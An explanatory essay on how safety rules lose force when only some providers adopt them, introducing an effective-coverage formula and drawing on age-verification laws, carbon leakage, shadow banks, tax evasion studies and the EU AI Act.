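# Partial adoption of safety rules: displacement, evasion and how many must take part

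## What does it mean for a safety rule to be only partly adopted?

A safety rule requires people who do something risky to take a precaution. Common examples in AI are requirements to log what a system does, label its output as machine-made, screen customers, and test a model before release. Almost no such rule binds everyone in its field. Companies that have accepted the rule or are subject to it are adopters, and the rest are outsiders. Customers can often choose between them.

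Economists encountered this problem long before AI. During the financial crisis, Goodhart (2008) argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that any regulation that meaningfully constrains firms puts them at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business moves to the unregulated firms. A rule that doesn't disadvantage its adopters avoids this problem, but probably changes little. In *Border problems*, Goodhart and Lastra (2010) distinguished two porous boundaries: one between regulated and less regulated firms, and one between states with different laws.

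### Why a rule covers only part of a field

Sometimes the rule is voluntary. In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as a voluntary guideline for complying with the EU's AI Act. The French developer Mistral reportedly committed to it. A developer that declines to sign must still comply with the Act, but has to show by other means that it does.

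A law applies whether or not the people it covers consent, but only within its jurisdiction. *Article 2* of the EU's AI Act extends the law to companies in other countries if people use their systems' output in the EU. The Act does not cover systems with no link to the EU market.

Legislators also spare small actors, for whom the fixed costs of compliance are most burdensome. Some of the AI Act's rules vary with the size of the company (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Policy*). Other duties depend on the size of the model and apply only above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training computation, counted in operations. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations. Above it, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and could pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

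Other rules bind one stage of a supply chain. Most of the AI Act's duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, with lighter duties for the businesses that import, distribute or use it. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, sees a gap here, because removing a model's safeguards takes too little computation to meet any threshold for significance.

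According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Act also exempts research and prototyping before release, and systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security use. The Act's own logging duty, in *Article 12*, covers only "high-risk" systems. It starts to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so in December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

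### How activity ends up ungoverned

Take a single piece of activity, say one task that a customer hands to an AI agent (a program that carries out work in many steps without supervision at each one). It can escape a rule in four ways:

- It was with an outsider all along.
- It moves from an adopter to an outsider that offers something similar. This is substitution.
- It stays with an adopter, but the customer gets round the rule there, for example by appearing to be in another country. This is circumvention.
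- It stays with an adopter whose compliance is nominal: the company has signed the pledge or published the policy, without the conduct that the policy exists to produce.

The age-verification laws that 25 US states have passed since 2023 show three of these. The laws require pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. According to *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026), Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors from most of these states. XVideos and XNXX, the next largest, carried on without any checks, apparently counting on the difficulty of enforcing state laws against foreign companies. Their visitors did not have to do anything. Pornhub's visitors could switch to a site without checks or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection seem to come from somewhere else. Only about a tenth of the time that people had spent on the leading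 sites disappeared altogether.

The statutes applied to XVideos and XNXX, and Brown and colleagues call the sites' behaviour noncompliance. But to a visitor, a site that openly ignores a law is much the same as one the law never reached, so it makes sense to count both as outsiders.

Circumvention is the hardest of these to observe. Traffic statistics that infer location from internet addresses place VPN users in another state, so visits from the regulated state seem to fall even though those users never stopped visiting. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by using a panel of people who had installed metering software on their own devices.

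AI has examples of both circumvention and outsiders. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre linked the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks to hacking frameworks used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers are a case of circumvention because they pass on access to a commercial model, so the attacker avoids the developer's checks on its customers. The open models belong with the outsiders. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. Gomes notes that free tools now make this possible on ordinary consumer machines, without the monitoring that a cloud service allows. The outsider can therefore be a file on the user's own computer as well as a company.

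Companies that comply with a rule in name only may do so cynically or in good faith. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls and errors, but that many serious failures in work shared between people and AI come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. A company could keep such logs diligently for years and still find, after an accident, that it had recorded the wrong things.

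### Avoidance and evasion

Some of these escapes are lawful. In tax law, evasion means escaping a rule by breaking it, and avoidance means escaping it by a lawful arrangement. The UK government's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) describes tax avoidance as bending the rules to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended. Transparency International's *Tax Evasion* notes that the line between the two is often unclear in practice because intention is difficult to prove.

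The US controls on exports of advanced AI chips have led to both evasion and avoidance. Gomes describes a case of evasion in which a network used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A laboratory avoids the rule when it buys a larger number of weaker chips that the controls do not cover.

Yew and colleagues study conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, drawing on precedents from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave them crops with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified". Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Yew and colleagues foresee companies responding to the AI Act by, among other things, adding a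 human reviewer to a system and arguing that it is no longer autonomous enough to count as an AI system. People tend to over-rely on advice from AI, so the reviewer might not make the product any safer. These are forecasts, and by mid-2025 there was little documentation of companies doing this in response to the Act.

Avoidance and evasion do the same damage to a rule's coverage but call for different remedies. More inspectors may catch a smuggler, but preventing a lawful purchase requires redrafting the rule.

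### Effective coverage

People usually quote a rule's nominal coverage, the share of activity that took place at adopters before the rule began. This figure is easy to find and often fairly high, though it is modest for carbon markets. In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) report that 38 trading systems were operating in 2025, covering about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Whether it is high or low, nominal coverage is a poor guide to how much the rule governs once people have had time to react.

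Public health has a similar problem, because crude coverage counts everyone who receives a treatment, whether or not it helps them. *Effective Coverage* (Ng, Fullman and colleagues, 2014) defines a stricter measure, the fraction of the potential health gain that the health system delivers. A review, *Effective coverage as a new approach to health system performance assessment*, writes this as (U/N) × Q, where U is the number of people who use a treatment, N is the number who need it and Q is the quality of what they get. Mexico's health ministry adopted the measure in 2001. Comparing crude and effective coverage for hypertension suggested that in some states many patients had access to treatment but did not get the intended benefit.

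A safety rule needs a further term, because people seldom go out of their way to escape a medical treatment and they do go out of their way to escape rules. The effective coverage of a rule, E, is the share of all activity that the rule in fact governs:

E = s × (1 − m) × c

Here s is nominal coverage, m is the share of covered activity that moves to outsiders or evades the rule, and c is the share of the remainder that actually complies.

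In an invented example, a group of countries requires companies running AI agents to log the agents' every action. Of every 100 agent tasks, 80 ran at those companies before the rule took effect, so s = 0.8. A quarter of the 80 then move to operators elsewhere or are disguised to avoid logging, so m = 0.25 and 60 tasks remain. Of those 60, 54 have usable logs, so c = 0.9. The other 6 have logs with important gaps.

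E = 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.54

A minister could truthfully announce that the duty applies to companies with 80% of the market, while usable logs exist for only 54 of every 100 tasks. Of the 46 tasks without usable logs, 20 were never covered, 20 were moved or handled in ways that got around the rule, and 6 stayed with companies that complied in name only.

Because the terms multiply, E can never exceed the smallest of them, and recruiting more adopters is not always the best way to raise it. In the invented case, raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 brings E to about 0.61, halving m brings it to 0.63, and perfect record-keeping by the companies that remain brings it to 0.60.

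These calculations change one term and hold the others fixed, but in practice the terms may change together. Tougher inspection raises c, but it also gives customers and companies more reason to leave, which raises m. Recruitment may help in two ways, since each new adopter brings more activity under the rule and leaves fewer places to go. Chen and colleagues find a similar pattern in models of carbon markets, where less activity moves elsewhere when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions. The level of E at which a rule does its job is a separate threshold from the number of adopters needed before others join unprompted.

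### The leakage rate

Climate researchers more often use the leakage rate. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defined carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. For rules in general, the leakage rate is the increase in the regulated activity among outsiders divided by the decrease among adopters. These flows can be large and predictable, as the IPCC report on forests *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry* warns, even though the word "leakage" suggests small, accidental ones.

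A rule can have high leakage and still have high coverage. For example, adopters might host 80 of 100 units of some activity before a rule takes effect. If their total then falls to 76 and the outsiders' total rises from 20 to 24, the leakage rate is 4/4, or 100%. This is tolerable if the rule is a duty to keep logs, because adopters still host 76% of the activity. But a cap meant to shrink the activity would have achieved nothing, because the total is still 100.

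Now suppose the adopters start with only 20 units and cut them to 10, while the outsiders go from 80 to 81. Leakage is 1/10, or 10%, and a cap with this result lowers the world total by nine units. A logging duty with the same result would be close to useless, because 81 of the remaining 91 units would go unlogged.

### Different rules, different failures

*Article 12* requires automatic logs so that people can trace how a high-risk system behaved and monitor it after sale. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. If half the operators in a field keep such logs, investigators have records of roughly half the activity, which is still useful. The loss is worse when an incident passes through several operators in turn, because one missing log can prevent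 investigators from tracing the whole sequence.

Gomes says that a watermark makes a model's output less anonymous by connecting it to its source, though it cannot prevent misuse. When only some developers use watermarks, a reliable mark on a picture still identifies it as synthetic. But the absence of a mark shows very little, and a viewer who has grown used to seeing marks may take an unmarked fake for a photograph.

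An average like m conceals which customers leave when a supplier starts screening. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supplier has 1,000 customers, of whom 10 are dangerous, and begins to check them all. Fifty of the 990 harmless customers leave because the paperwork annoys them, and 8 of the 10 dangerous ones leave because they expect to be refused. Only 58 of the 1,000 customers have gone, so m is under 6% and the supplier's coverage looks excellent. But it now screens only 2 of the 10 dangerous customers, and the other 8 need to find just one supplier outside the rule that doesn't check.

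A ceiling on activity, such as a cap on emissions, can lose some of its effect even when every adopter complies fully. Production may move to places without a cap, but the IPCC also describes leakage without relocation. When the capped countries burn less fuel, the world price of fuel falls, and countries without a cap burn more of it, which cancels part of the reduction. A cap can also reduce emissions outside the capped countries. If it pushes adopters to develop cleaner technology and outsiders then take it up, emissions fall in both groups and the leakage rate is negative.

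## How much activity moves when only some providers comply?

The share of activity that moves varies widely between fields. When Pornhub and other large pornography sites restricted access in US states with age-verification laws, about four-fifths of the time people had spent on those sites continued, either there or at a competitor. In models of carbon pricing, the leakage rate averages only 14%, and studies of past emissions had found no leakage by 2013. In US mortgage lending, regulation seems to explain somewhat more than half of the growth of lenders not covered by banking rules.

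### Following 100 hours of browsing

The most detailed measurements come from Brown and colleagues. Comscore, a company that measures internet audiences, gave them browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones, covering January 2022 to December 2024. The records show which sites each device visited and for how long, even when its owner was using a VPN.

The researchers used difference-in-differences. For each state that lost access to Pornhub, they took a window from 16 weeks before the block to 8 weeks after it and compared the change in viewing on devices in that state with the change in states where Pornhub had not shut down. They left out states that had already lost access, because people there might still have been adjusting. Then they pooled the comparisons. The method assumes that viewing in both groups of states would have followed the same path without the block. Nobody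 can test that directly, but time spent on Pornhub followed similar trends in the two groups before the block.

By the second month, weekly time on Pornhub had fallen by 0.76 minutes per device, a 54% drop from 1.40 minutes. (The averages are small because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site.) XVideos gained 0.32 minutes and XNXX 0.16. Total time across the more than 200,000 adult sites in the data fell by 8%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 11%.

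To see where the time went, Brown and colleagues sorted the 25 most popular adult sites by whether they had restricted access in states with these laws.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Out of every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| It was already at sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | about 50 |
| It stayed at sites that restricted access, apparently through VPNs | 1.41 | 30 |
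| It moved to sites that never restricted access | 0.49 | 10 |
| It ended | 0.49 | 10 |

Nearly all the time that moved went to XVideos and XNXX. The researchers found no meaningful movement to "fringe" sites outside the top 25, although many were available.

"Ended" here means ended on adult sites. The laws do not cover social media, where some pornography also circulates, and estimated time on TikTok and Reddit rose a little after the blocks, though these estimates are imprecise. Together, the changes at TikTok, Reddit and Twitter/X come to less than half of the time that disappeared.

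### What the laws governed

We can apply the effective-coverage formula, E = s × (1 − m) × c, to these figures. The adopters, which are the sites that restricted access, had 2.39 of the 4.68 minutes people spent on the top 25 sites, so nominal coverage, s, was 0.51. Of those 2.39 minutes, 1.90 either moved to an outsider or continued through a VPN, so m is about 0.8. If the restrictions worked on everyone who did not get round them, c is 1.

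E = 0.51 × (1 − 0.8) × 1 ≈ 0.10

The laws applied to all of this viewing, and the providers that complied accounted for half of it, but the laws ended only about a tenth of the viewing time. By this estimate, hardly any of the viewing that continued went through the age checks legislators had asked for.

Adopters lost 0.98 minutes and outsiders gained 0.49, so leakage was 50%. This rate understates the loss of coverage because it leaves out VPN users, whose time never left the adopters. They account for the largest loss of coverage in the study.

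The VPN estimate is also the least reliable of the four. Comscore does not record whether a device is using a VPN, so Brown and colleagues counted all the time that remained at the adopters as circumvention. They acknowledge that this includes people who lawfully proved their age, but expect that group to be unimportant because Pornhub, which offered no age check in the states it blocked, had the vast majority of the adopters' time. In their figures, however, Pornhub had 1.40 of the 2.39 minutes, or 59%. The other adopters had 0.99 minutes and kept about 0.77 of them, calculated by subtracting Pornhub's losses from the total losses. They lost roughly a fifth of their time, while Pornhub lost more than half.

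Some of these other sites did let people in after an age check, which may explain part of the difference, but timing may explain more. The researchers classified sites partly from news reports and partly by testing them in May 2026, well over a year after the browsing data end. A site that began restricting access in 2025 could count as an adopter even though its visitors in 2024 faced no restrictions.

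Of the original 100 hours, about 14 remained on Pornhub, most likely through VPNs, and about 16 remained at the other adopters, where the explanation is less clear. If all 16 followed a lawful age check, effective coverage would be about 27% instead of 10%. That is roughly the upper limit, and still only about half of nominal coverage, although Louisiana complicates the estimate slightly because Pornhub stayed open there with an age check.

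### How far the browsing results carry

The panel includes only adults, whereas the laws are meant to protect children. The indirect evidence on teenagers is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 gave up less of their viewing than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they made more use of VPNs, and teenagers may resemble them. But viewing fell more on computers in households with children than in those without. In every group examined, total time on adult sites fell by 15% or less.

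Comscore also misses private browsing, such as Chrome's Incognito mode. Private browsing doesn't hide a visitor's location, so it doesn't help them get past a block, but people who use it may respond differently from people who don't. Desktop computers make up 87% of the panel's devices, while Pornhub reports that about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. These gaps make the split of 50, 30, 10 and 10 less certain for the country as a whole. They cast less doubt on the finding that people both switched sites and used VPNs, because it held for both desktop and mobile devices.

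Eight weeks is a short time to observe a change in habits, and the law was unsettled throughout. The Supreme Court did not uphold the Texas statute until June 2025, by six votes to three, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and Florida and other states have more recently sued XVideos and XNXX. The ruling and the lawsuits could each have led noncompliant providers to comply.

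By August 2025, few adult sites appeared to use age-verification software in Georgia or Texas. For Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, researchers in effect browsed from each state, visiting the million most popular websites and looking for software from 30 known age-verification suppliers. They detected it on 13.7% of self-labelled adult sites in Georgia and 14.8% in Texas. These are minimum figures for compliance, because a crawler can miss a check that appears only at login, and a site that blocks a whole state doesn't need the software.

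Even allowing for that, the result is far from the 51% nominal coverage in Brown and colleagues' data. Much of the gap probably comes from the unit of measurement, because a few very large sites account for much of the viewing. Counting providers can therefore give a very different coverage figure from counting hours, even for the same rule.

### Why search data cannot give the amounts

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied the same laws using free data from Google Trends, which tracks what people search for, instead of an expensive panel like Comscore's. It used a synthetic control, which estimates how searches in a state would have developed without the law from data on states that had none. Over the three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% below this estimate, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% above it and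 searches for VPNs were 23.6% above it.

Google Trends reports a term's share of all searches, rescaled so that the term's own busiest week equals 100, rather than the number of searches. A 51% fall for Pornhub and a 48% rise for XVideos therefore do not show that XVideos picked up nearly everything Pornhub lost. If people searched for Pornhub 1,000 times a week and for XVideos 400 times before a law, the fall would be 510 searches and the rise only 192.

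The same problem affects the results in Google's points. In their March 2025 draft, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang and colleagues report that Pornhub lost about 140 points in the first month and XVideos gained 137, and they call these changes roughly equal. But a point represents a different amount for each site. In the Comscore data, which are in minutes, XVideos gained only about two-fifths of what Pornhub lost.

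Searches for VPNs are even harder to convert into an amount of activity. One search may lead to a subscription that someone uses for years, or to nothing. Because Google Trends infers location from internet addresses, VPN use can exaggerate the fall in searches for Pornhub. The data also aren't broken down by age, and they exclude people who type a site's address directly.

Lang and colleagues checked their search data against traffic estimates from SimilarWeb, another measurement company, and found correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos. This is good evidence that searches and visits rise and fall together, though it doesn't show how many visits one point in the search data represents. Search data are best for quickly learning which way people are moving, and the two studies agree on that direction. Brown and colleagues also cite work by Agarwal and coauthors, who used traffic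 data from five states with these laws and ten without, and likewise found that people moved to noncompliant sites and that visits fell overall.

### Carbon emissions

Most estimates of leakage from carbon pricing come from models. A modeller represents production and trade in equations, imposes a carbon policy on some countries, and compares the result with a run in which no country has the policy. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, pooled 310 such estimates from 25 studies. The typical range was 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%, or 14 extra tonnes emitted elsewhere for every 100 tonnes cut.

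Some of those 14 tonnes arise without factories or customers moving. In the 2013 working-paper version, Branger and Quirion found that models of the whole economy gave leakage rates about 6 percentage points higher than models of particular industries, other things being equal. They suggest this is because whole-economy models include the effect of cheaper fuel on countries without a carbon price, which most industry models leave out. Only 13% of the estimates came from industry models, so the 6-point difference is rough, but movement of production alone probably accounts for well under 14 tonnes.

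Enlarging the participating group from Europe, with 15% of world emissions, to China and most of the industrialised countries, with 71%, also lowered the leakage rate by about 7 percentage points. All these comparisons are somewhat uncertain, because about half of the variation between estimates remained unexplained, mainly owing to differences between the models.

Studies of actual carbon markets suggest less leakage than models do. Branger and Quirion reported in 2013 that econometric studies of past data, including work on the EU's emissions market, had so far found no evidence of it. Concern about leakage persisted, and Cameron and Baudry (2022), in *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment*, still described a gap between how politicians discussed it and what the economic literature had found.

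The EU gives free emission permits to industries it considers likely to move, such as aluminium, so the companies with the strongest reason to leave faced a weaker version of the carbon-pricing rule. The studies detected no leakage under that version, but companies might have moved under a stricter one.

### Mortgage lending

In the United States, banks compete for mortgage customers with shadow banks, which lend money but do not take deposits and so escape much of the regulation that applies to banks. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) reports that shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, while the regulatory burden on banks grew.

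Regulation presumably caused only part of the change, because some customers would have left their banks anyway. Online lenders, whose technology made borrowing more convenient, grew especially fast, and the customers most likely to value convenience paid them higher interest rates.

Buchak and colleagues used geography to help separate the effects of regulation and technology. They examined four increases in the burden on banks, including higher capital requirements and a wave of mortgage-related lawsuits. Each affected some parts of the country more than others, so the researchers could compare places where local banks were under more or less pressure. They also built a simple model to estimate how much each cause contributed to the national trend. In their 2017 draft, they attributed about 55% of shadow banks' recent growth to the regulatory burden on banks and about 35% to technology.

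The 55% refers to the increase in shadow banks' market share, not to all mortgages. Suppose, with invented figures, that shadow banks went from making 25 of every 100 new mortgages to making 48. Regulation would account for 55% of that increase of 23, or about 13 mortgages. Banks made 75 of every 100 at the start, so the share of covered activity that moved because of the rules, m, would be about 17%.

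The mortgage study suggests that any claim about displacement has to account for how much outsiders would have grown without the rule. Brown and colleagues could estimate this by using other states as a comparison, whereas Buchak and colleagues had to rely more on a model, so their split is less certain. Looking only at the adopters is also a mistake. If banks make fewer risky loans after a reform, lending may have become safer, or the loans may have moved to lenders that the reform did not cover. Seru (2019), a coauthor of the mortgage study, argued in a lecture that an analysis of banking policy has to examine its effects on banks and shadow banks together.

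### Why the amounts differ

Some of the spread comes from how drastic the change was for customers. Pornhub's visitors lost the service altogether, whereas a carbon price makes a product more expensive, and many customers will pay the higher price. If Pornhub had met the laws everywhere with a quick and private age check, fewer people might have left. Louisiana's system comes closest to this, since it tells the site only whether a visitor is over 18. Even there, Lang and colleagues found that searches for Pornhub fell sharply.

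Displacement also depends on how good the alternative is. Pornhub and XVideos are both free video sites with similar layouts, so a visitor loses little by switching. Brown and colleagues cite a study by Madio and coauthors of an earlier episode, in which Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders after a newspaper article about child abuse material. Users moved to competing sites even though no law was involved. Foreign steel and cement are less perfect substitutes for the local product. Trade models represent how readily buyers swap domestic goods for imports with a parameter called the Armington elasticity. In Branger and Quirion's analysis, leakage estimates based on a high elasticity were about 3.4 points above those based on a low one. This modest effect would not by itself explain the gap between 14% for carbon and 50% for the websites.

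Switching providers can be easy for different reasons. A website visitor can change sites in seconds. A mortgage is a large, slow transaction, but someone taking out a new one has to choose a lender anyway, so shadow banks can take business from regulated banks even if no current borrower leaves.

Easy circumvention can keep people from switching providers at all. People still spent 0.64 minutes on Pornhub after the block, more than the 0.47 minutes that XVideos and XNXX gained combined. Many evidently preferred to disguise their location and keep using the site they knew, although free competitors were easy to reach. A factory facing a carbon price has no close equivalent, because it cannot disguise its location.

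A factory is also hard to move. The owner of a steelworks or cement kiln has already paid for it and will usually keep it running as long as sales cover the day-to-day costs, including the carbon price. The rule is more likely to influence where the owner builds the next one. This kind of leakage would take years or decades to appear, so the reassuring studies of the early carbon markets may have been done too soon to detect it. AI data centres are also expensive and stay where they are, but a customer who uses one over the internet can send the next task somewhere else.

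Finally, a provider that ignores the rules gains customers only for as long as it can safely do so. Louisiana's law allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each day of violation, but that is little threat to a foreign company if the state cannot collect. XVideos and XNXX have a Czech parent company. Being based abroad made it easier to ignore the states, but not every foreign-owned site did so. Pornhub, whose parent is based in Canada, restricted access. Brown and colleagues conjecture that Pornhub was more exposed because it was the best-known site and had already been through a scandal, and that it wanted to lead the industry's legal fight against the laws.

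A shadow bank breaks no rule by making a mortgage loan that a bank has declined, so there was nobody to punish. A country with a carbon price also can't fine a foreign steelmaker for emissions abroad, but it can charge for those emissions when the steel arrives at the border. In the models that Branger and Quirion reviewed, the mean leakage rate was 6% with such charges and 14% without them.

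## When does it pay to avoid or evade a rule?

A foreign website has little reason to check its visitors' ages if the state that demands the checks cannot collect a fine. More generally, evading a rule pays when evasion and the expected penalty together cost less than complying.

The reasoning comes from the economist Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility (the total value to them of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability) exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. On this view, some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder, so it extends easily to safety rules.

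In money terms, an actor gains by evading a rule when

e + p × (F + L) < C

Here C is the cost of complying and e is the cost of evading. F is the fine, L is whatever else the evader would lose, such as customers or the right to sell, and p is the probability of incurring those losses.

In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to declare, and hides some of it if the probability of detection times the penalty rate is lower than the tax rate. If the tax rate is 40% and the penalty is 80% of any undeclared income, a taxpayer gains on average by hiding income whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Few tax authorities audit close to half of all taxpayers, so the model seems to predict far more cheating than most rich countries have.

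For lawful avoidance, p would be zero if everyone agreed that the arrangement was lawful, but often they don't. Yew and colleagues describe a case in which Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric privacy did not apply to conduct on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. A company that relies on a doubtful reading of a law must therefore also account for an expected penalty, though usually a smaller one than an outright evader faces.

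### An example from the EU's AI Act

Yew and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that making an AI system comply with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000. Many systems would presumably cost much less.

Under Article 99 of the Act, the maximum fine depends on the violation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for practices the Act bans, and up to €15 million or 3% for neglecting a provider's duties for a high-risk system, including logging. Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for most companies, but the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

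Consider a provider of a high-risk system once those duties apply, in December 2027 or later. Suppose that evasion itself costs nothing and that the company would lose only the fine. With a fine of €15 million, evasion pays if

p < 400,000 / 15,000,000 ≈ 2.7%

The chance that a company pays a fine, p, can fall below even 2.7%, because several steps must succeed first. If the authorities investigate one provider in ten, prove half of the violations among those, and collect half of the resulting fines, p is only 2.5%.

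The break-even chance varies greatly with the size of the company:

| Worldwide annual turnover | Maximum fine | Evasion pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million (small company) | €300,000 | any level, even 100% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 2.7% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 0.13% |

For the small company in the first row, the largest possible fine is less than the cost of complying. The lower cap on fines protects small companies from ruin, but it also means that a fine alone cannot deter a small company with high compliance costs from breaking the rule.

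These are also maximum fines. If a regulator typically fined the middle company a tenth of the maximum, or €1.5 million, evasion would pay whenever the chance of detection was below about 27%.

Losing the market may therefore matter more than the fine. The authorities can order a company to withdraw a system that breaks the rules. Suppose the middle company earns €5 million in profit from EU sales of the system, and the scandal would cost it another €2 million in contracts elsewhere. With the smaller fine of €1.5 million, its total loss would be €8.5 million, and the break-even chance drops from 27% to 4.7%. For the small company, putting €2 million of profit at risk lowers the break-even chance to about 17%. A company with no EU sales to lose, or no reputation to protect, would have less reason to comply.

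The calculation treats a 1% chance of losing €15 million as equivalent to a certain loss of €150,000. A cautious company might comply even when evasion has the lower expected cost, because losing €15 million could ruin it. But a company with only €2 million in assets cannot pay €15 million, so its owners face a smaller loss than the law prescribes.

### How third-party reporting changes the odds

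If the fine is all an evader stands to lose, doubling it has the same effect in the formula as doubling the chance of paying it. Becker noted, however, that people with judicial experience generally thought the probability of conviction influenced offenders more than the severity of the punishment did. Raising the probability is also expensive. By one estimate Becker cites, US public spending on major felonies in 1965 was about $500 for each reported offence and $2,000 for each arrest.

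Information from a third party can raise the probability of detection much more cheaply. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied this in an experiment with the Danish tax authorities. Auditors thoroughly checked a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 tax filers and did not audit the other half. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

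Third parties report some kinds of income to the government, as employers do with salaries. For other kinds, such as many earnings from self-employment, the government has only the taxpayer's report. A 2010 draft of *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* put the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported.

Someone other than the taxpayer reported about 95% of all income. These figures imply that Danes evaded tax on roughly 2% of their income, and that nearly nine-tenths of the hidden income came from the 5% that nobody else reported.

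This helps explain why the tax model seemed to predict too much cheating. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez point out that the audit rate is a poor measure of a taxpayer's risk of getting caught, because a computer can check every return against the third party's report. Somebody with only a salary may have almost no chance of an audit and still be almost certain to get caught if they cheat. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the research, third-party reporting does more to explain low evasion in advanced economies than moral reluctance to cheat.

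The researchers assigned audits and letters at random, but they could not assign people to salaried work or self-employment, so the contrast between 0.3% and 37% is not an experimental result. Someone who wants to hide income may look for work where hiding it is easy. The letters give cleaner evidence that the probability of detection matters. Kleven and colleagues found that letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income, and that the effect was larger when the letter gave a higher probability of an audit.

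A safety rule is much harder to evade when someone other than the regulated company has a record of what the company did. A cloud provider's bills could help an inspector check a developer's account of how much computation it used. When a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no one else has such a record. A third party that also gains from the evasion is little help, because it may lie.

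### Why the riskiest users have most reason to leave

The activity that leaves an adopter is often riskier than average because dishonest customers have more reason to avoid a check. The check takes all customers the same time, but dishonest customers also risk the supplier refusing or reporting them.

Suppose that 10,000 people use an AI service and 200 of them want it for something dangerous. The service starts asking users who they are and what they are doing. Answering costs each user €10 in time and annoyance, and dangerous users also face an expected loss of €60 from exposure. Switching to a service that asks no questions costs between €0 and €100, spread evenly across users in both groups. Users leave if switching costs them less than staying, so 10% of ordinary users and 70% of dangerous ones leave.

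| | Ordinary users | Dangerous users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| Leave | 980 | 140 | 12.5% |
| Stay | 8,820 | 60 | 0.7% |

The proportion of dangerous users at the adopter has fallen by two-thirds, but 140 of them now use a service that does no checking.

Making the check quicker would mainly keep users who aren't dangerous. If it cost users €2 instead of €10, only 320 people would leave instead of 1,120, and the adopter would be much happier with the rule. But 124 of the 200 dangerous users would still leave, because the check was never their main reason for leaving. More of them would stay if outsiders were harder to reach. With the original check and switching costs of up to €200 instead of €100, the number of dangerous users who leave would fall to 70.

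All this assumes that dangerous users avoid a rule because it exposes them. A rule that is burdensome for other reasons drives away different users. If a safety test only raises the price of a service, the customers who leave will be those most sensitive to price, and they may be no more dangerous than anyone else. Some people also avoid identity checks because they value their privacy. The argument that dangerous users are the most likely to leave is therefore strongest for screening and for logs that investigators will read, and weaker for rules that mainly add expense.

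### Staying at 49 employees

Many rules begin to apply at a certain size, so a company may benefit from staying just below it. French companies with 50 employees must set up a works council, through which staff take part in the company's affairs, as well as a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among many other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012) found that many more companies reported 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns, a pattern economists call bunching.

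In the model that Garicano and colleagues revised in 2016, a manager who could profitably run a company of 53 people compares the profit from the last four with the cost of the duties that start at 50 employees. Part of that cost rises with the whole workforce, including the first 49. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, partly offset by a fixed saving. After that saving, hiring the fiftieth worker added costs equal to about 21% of an average worker's pay, on top of the fiftieth worker's own wages. Companies that would otherwise have had between 50 and 58 employees did better by stopping at 49.

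The companies just below the line were unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some could have grown. They also tended to stay at that size. About 12% of companies with 49 employees had the same number the following year, compared with 4% of those with 47.

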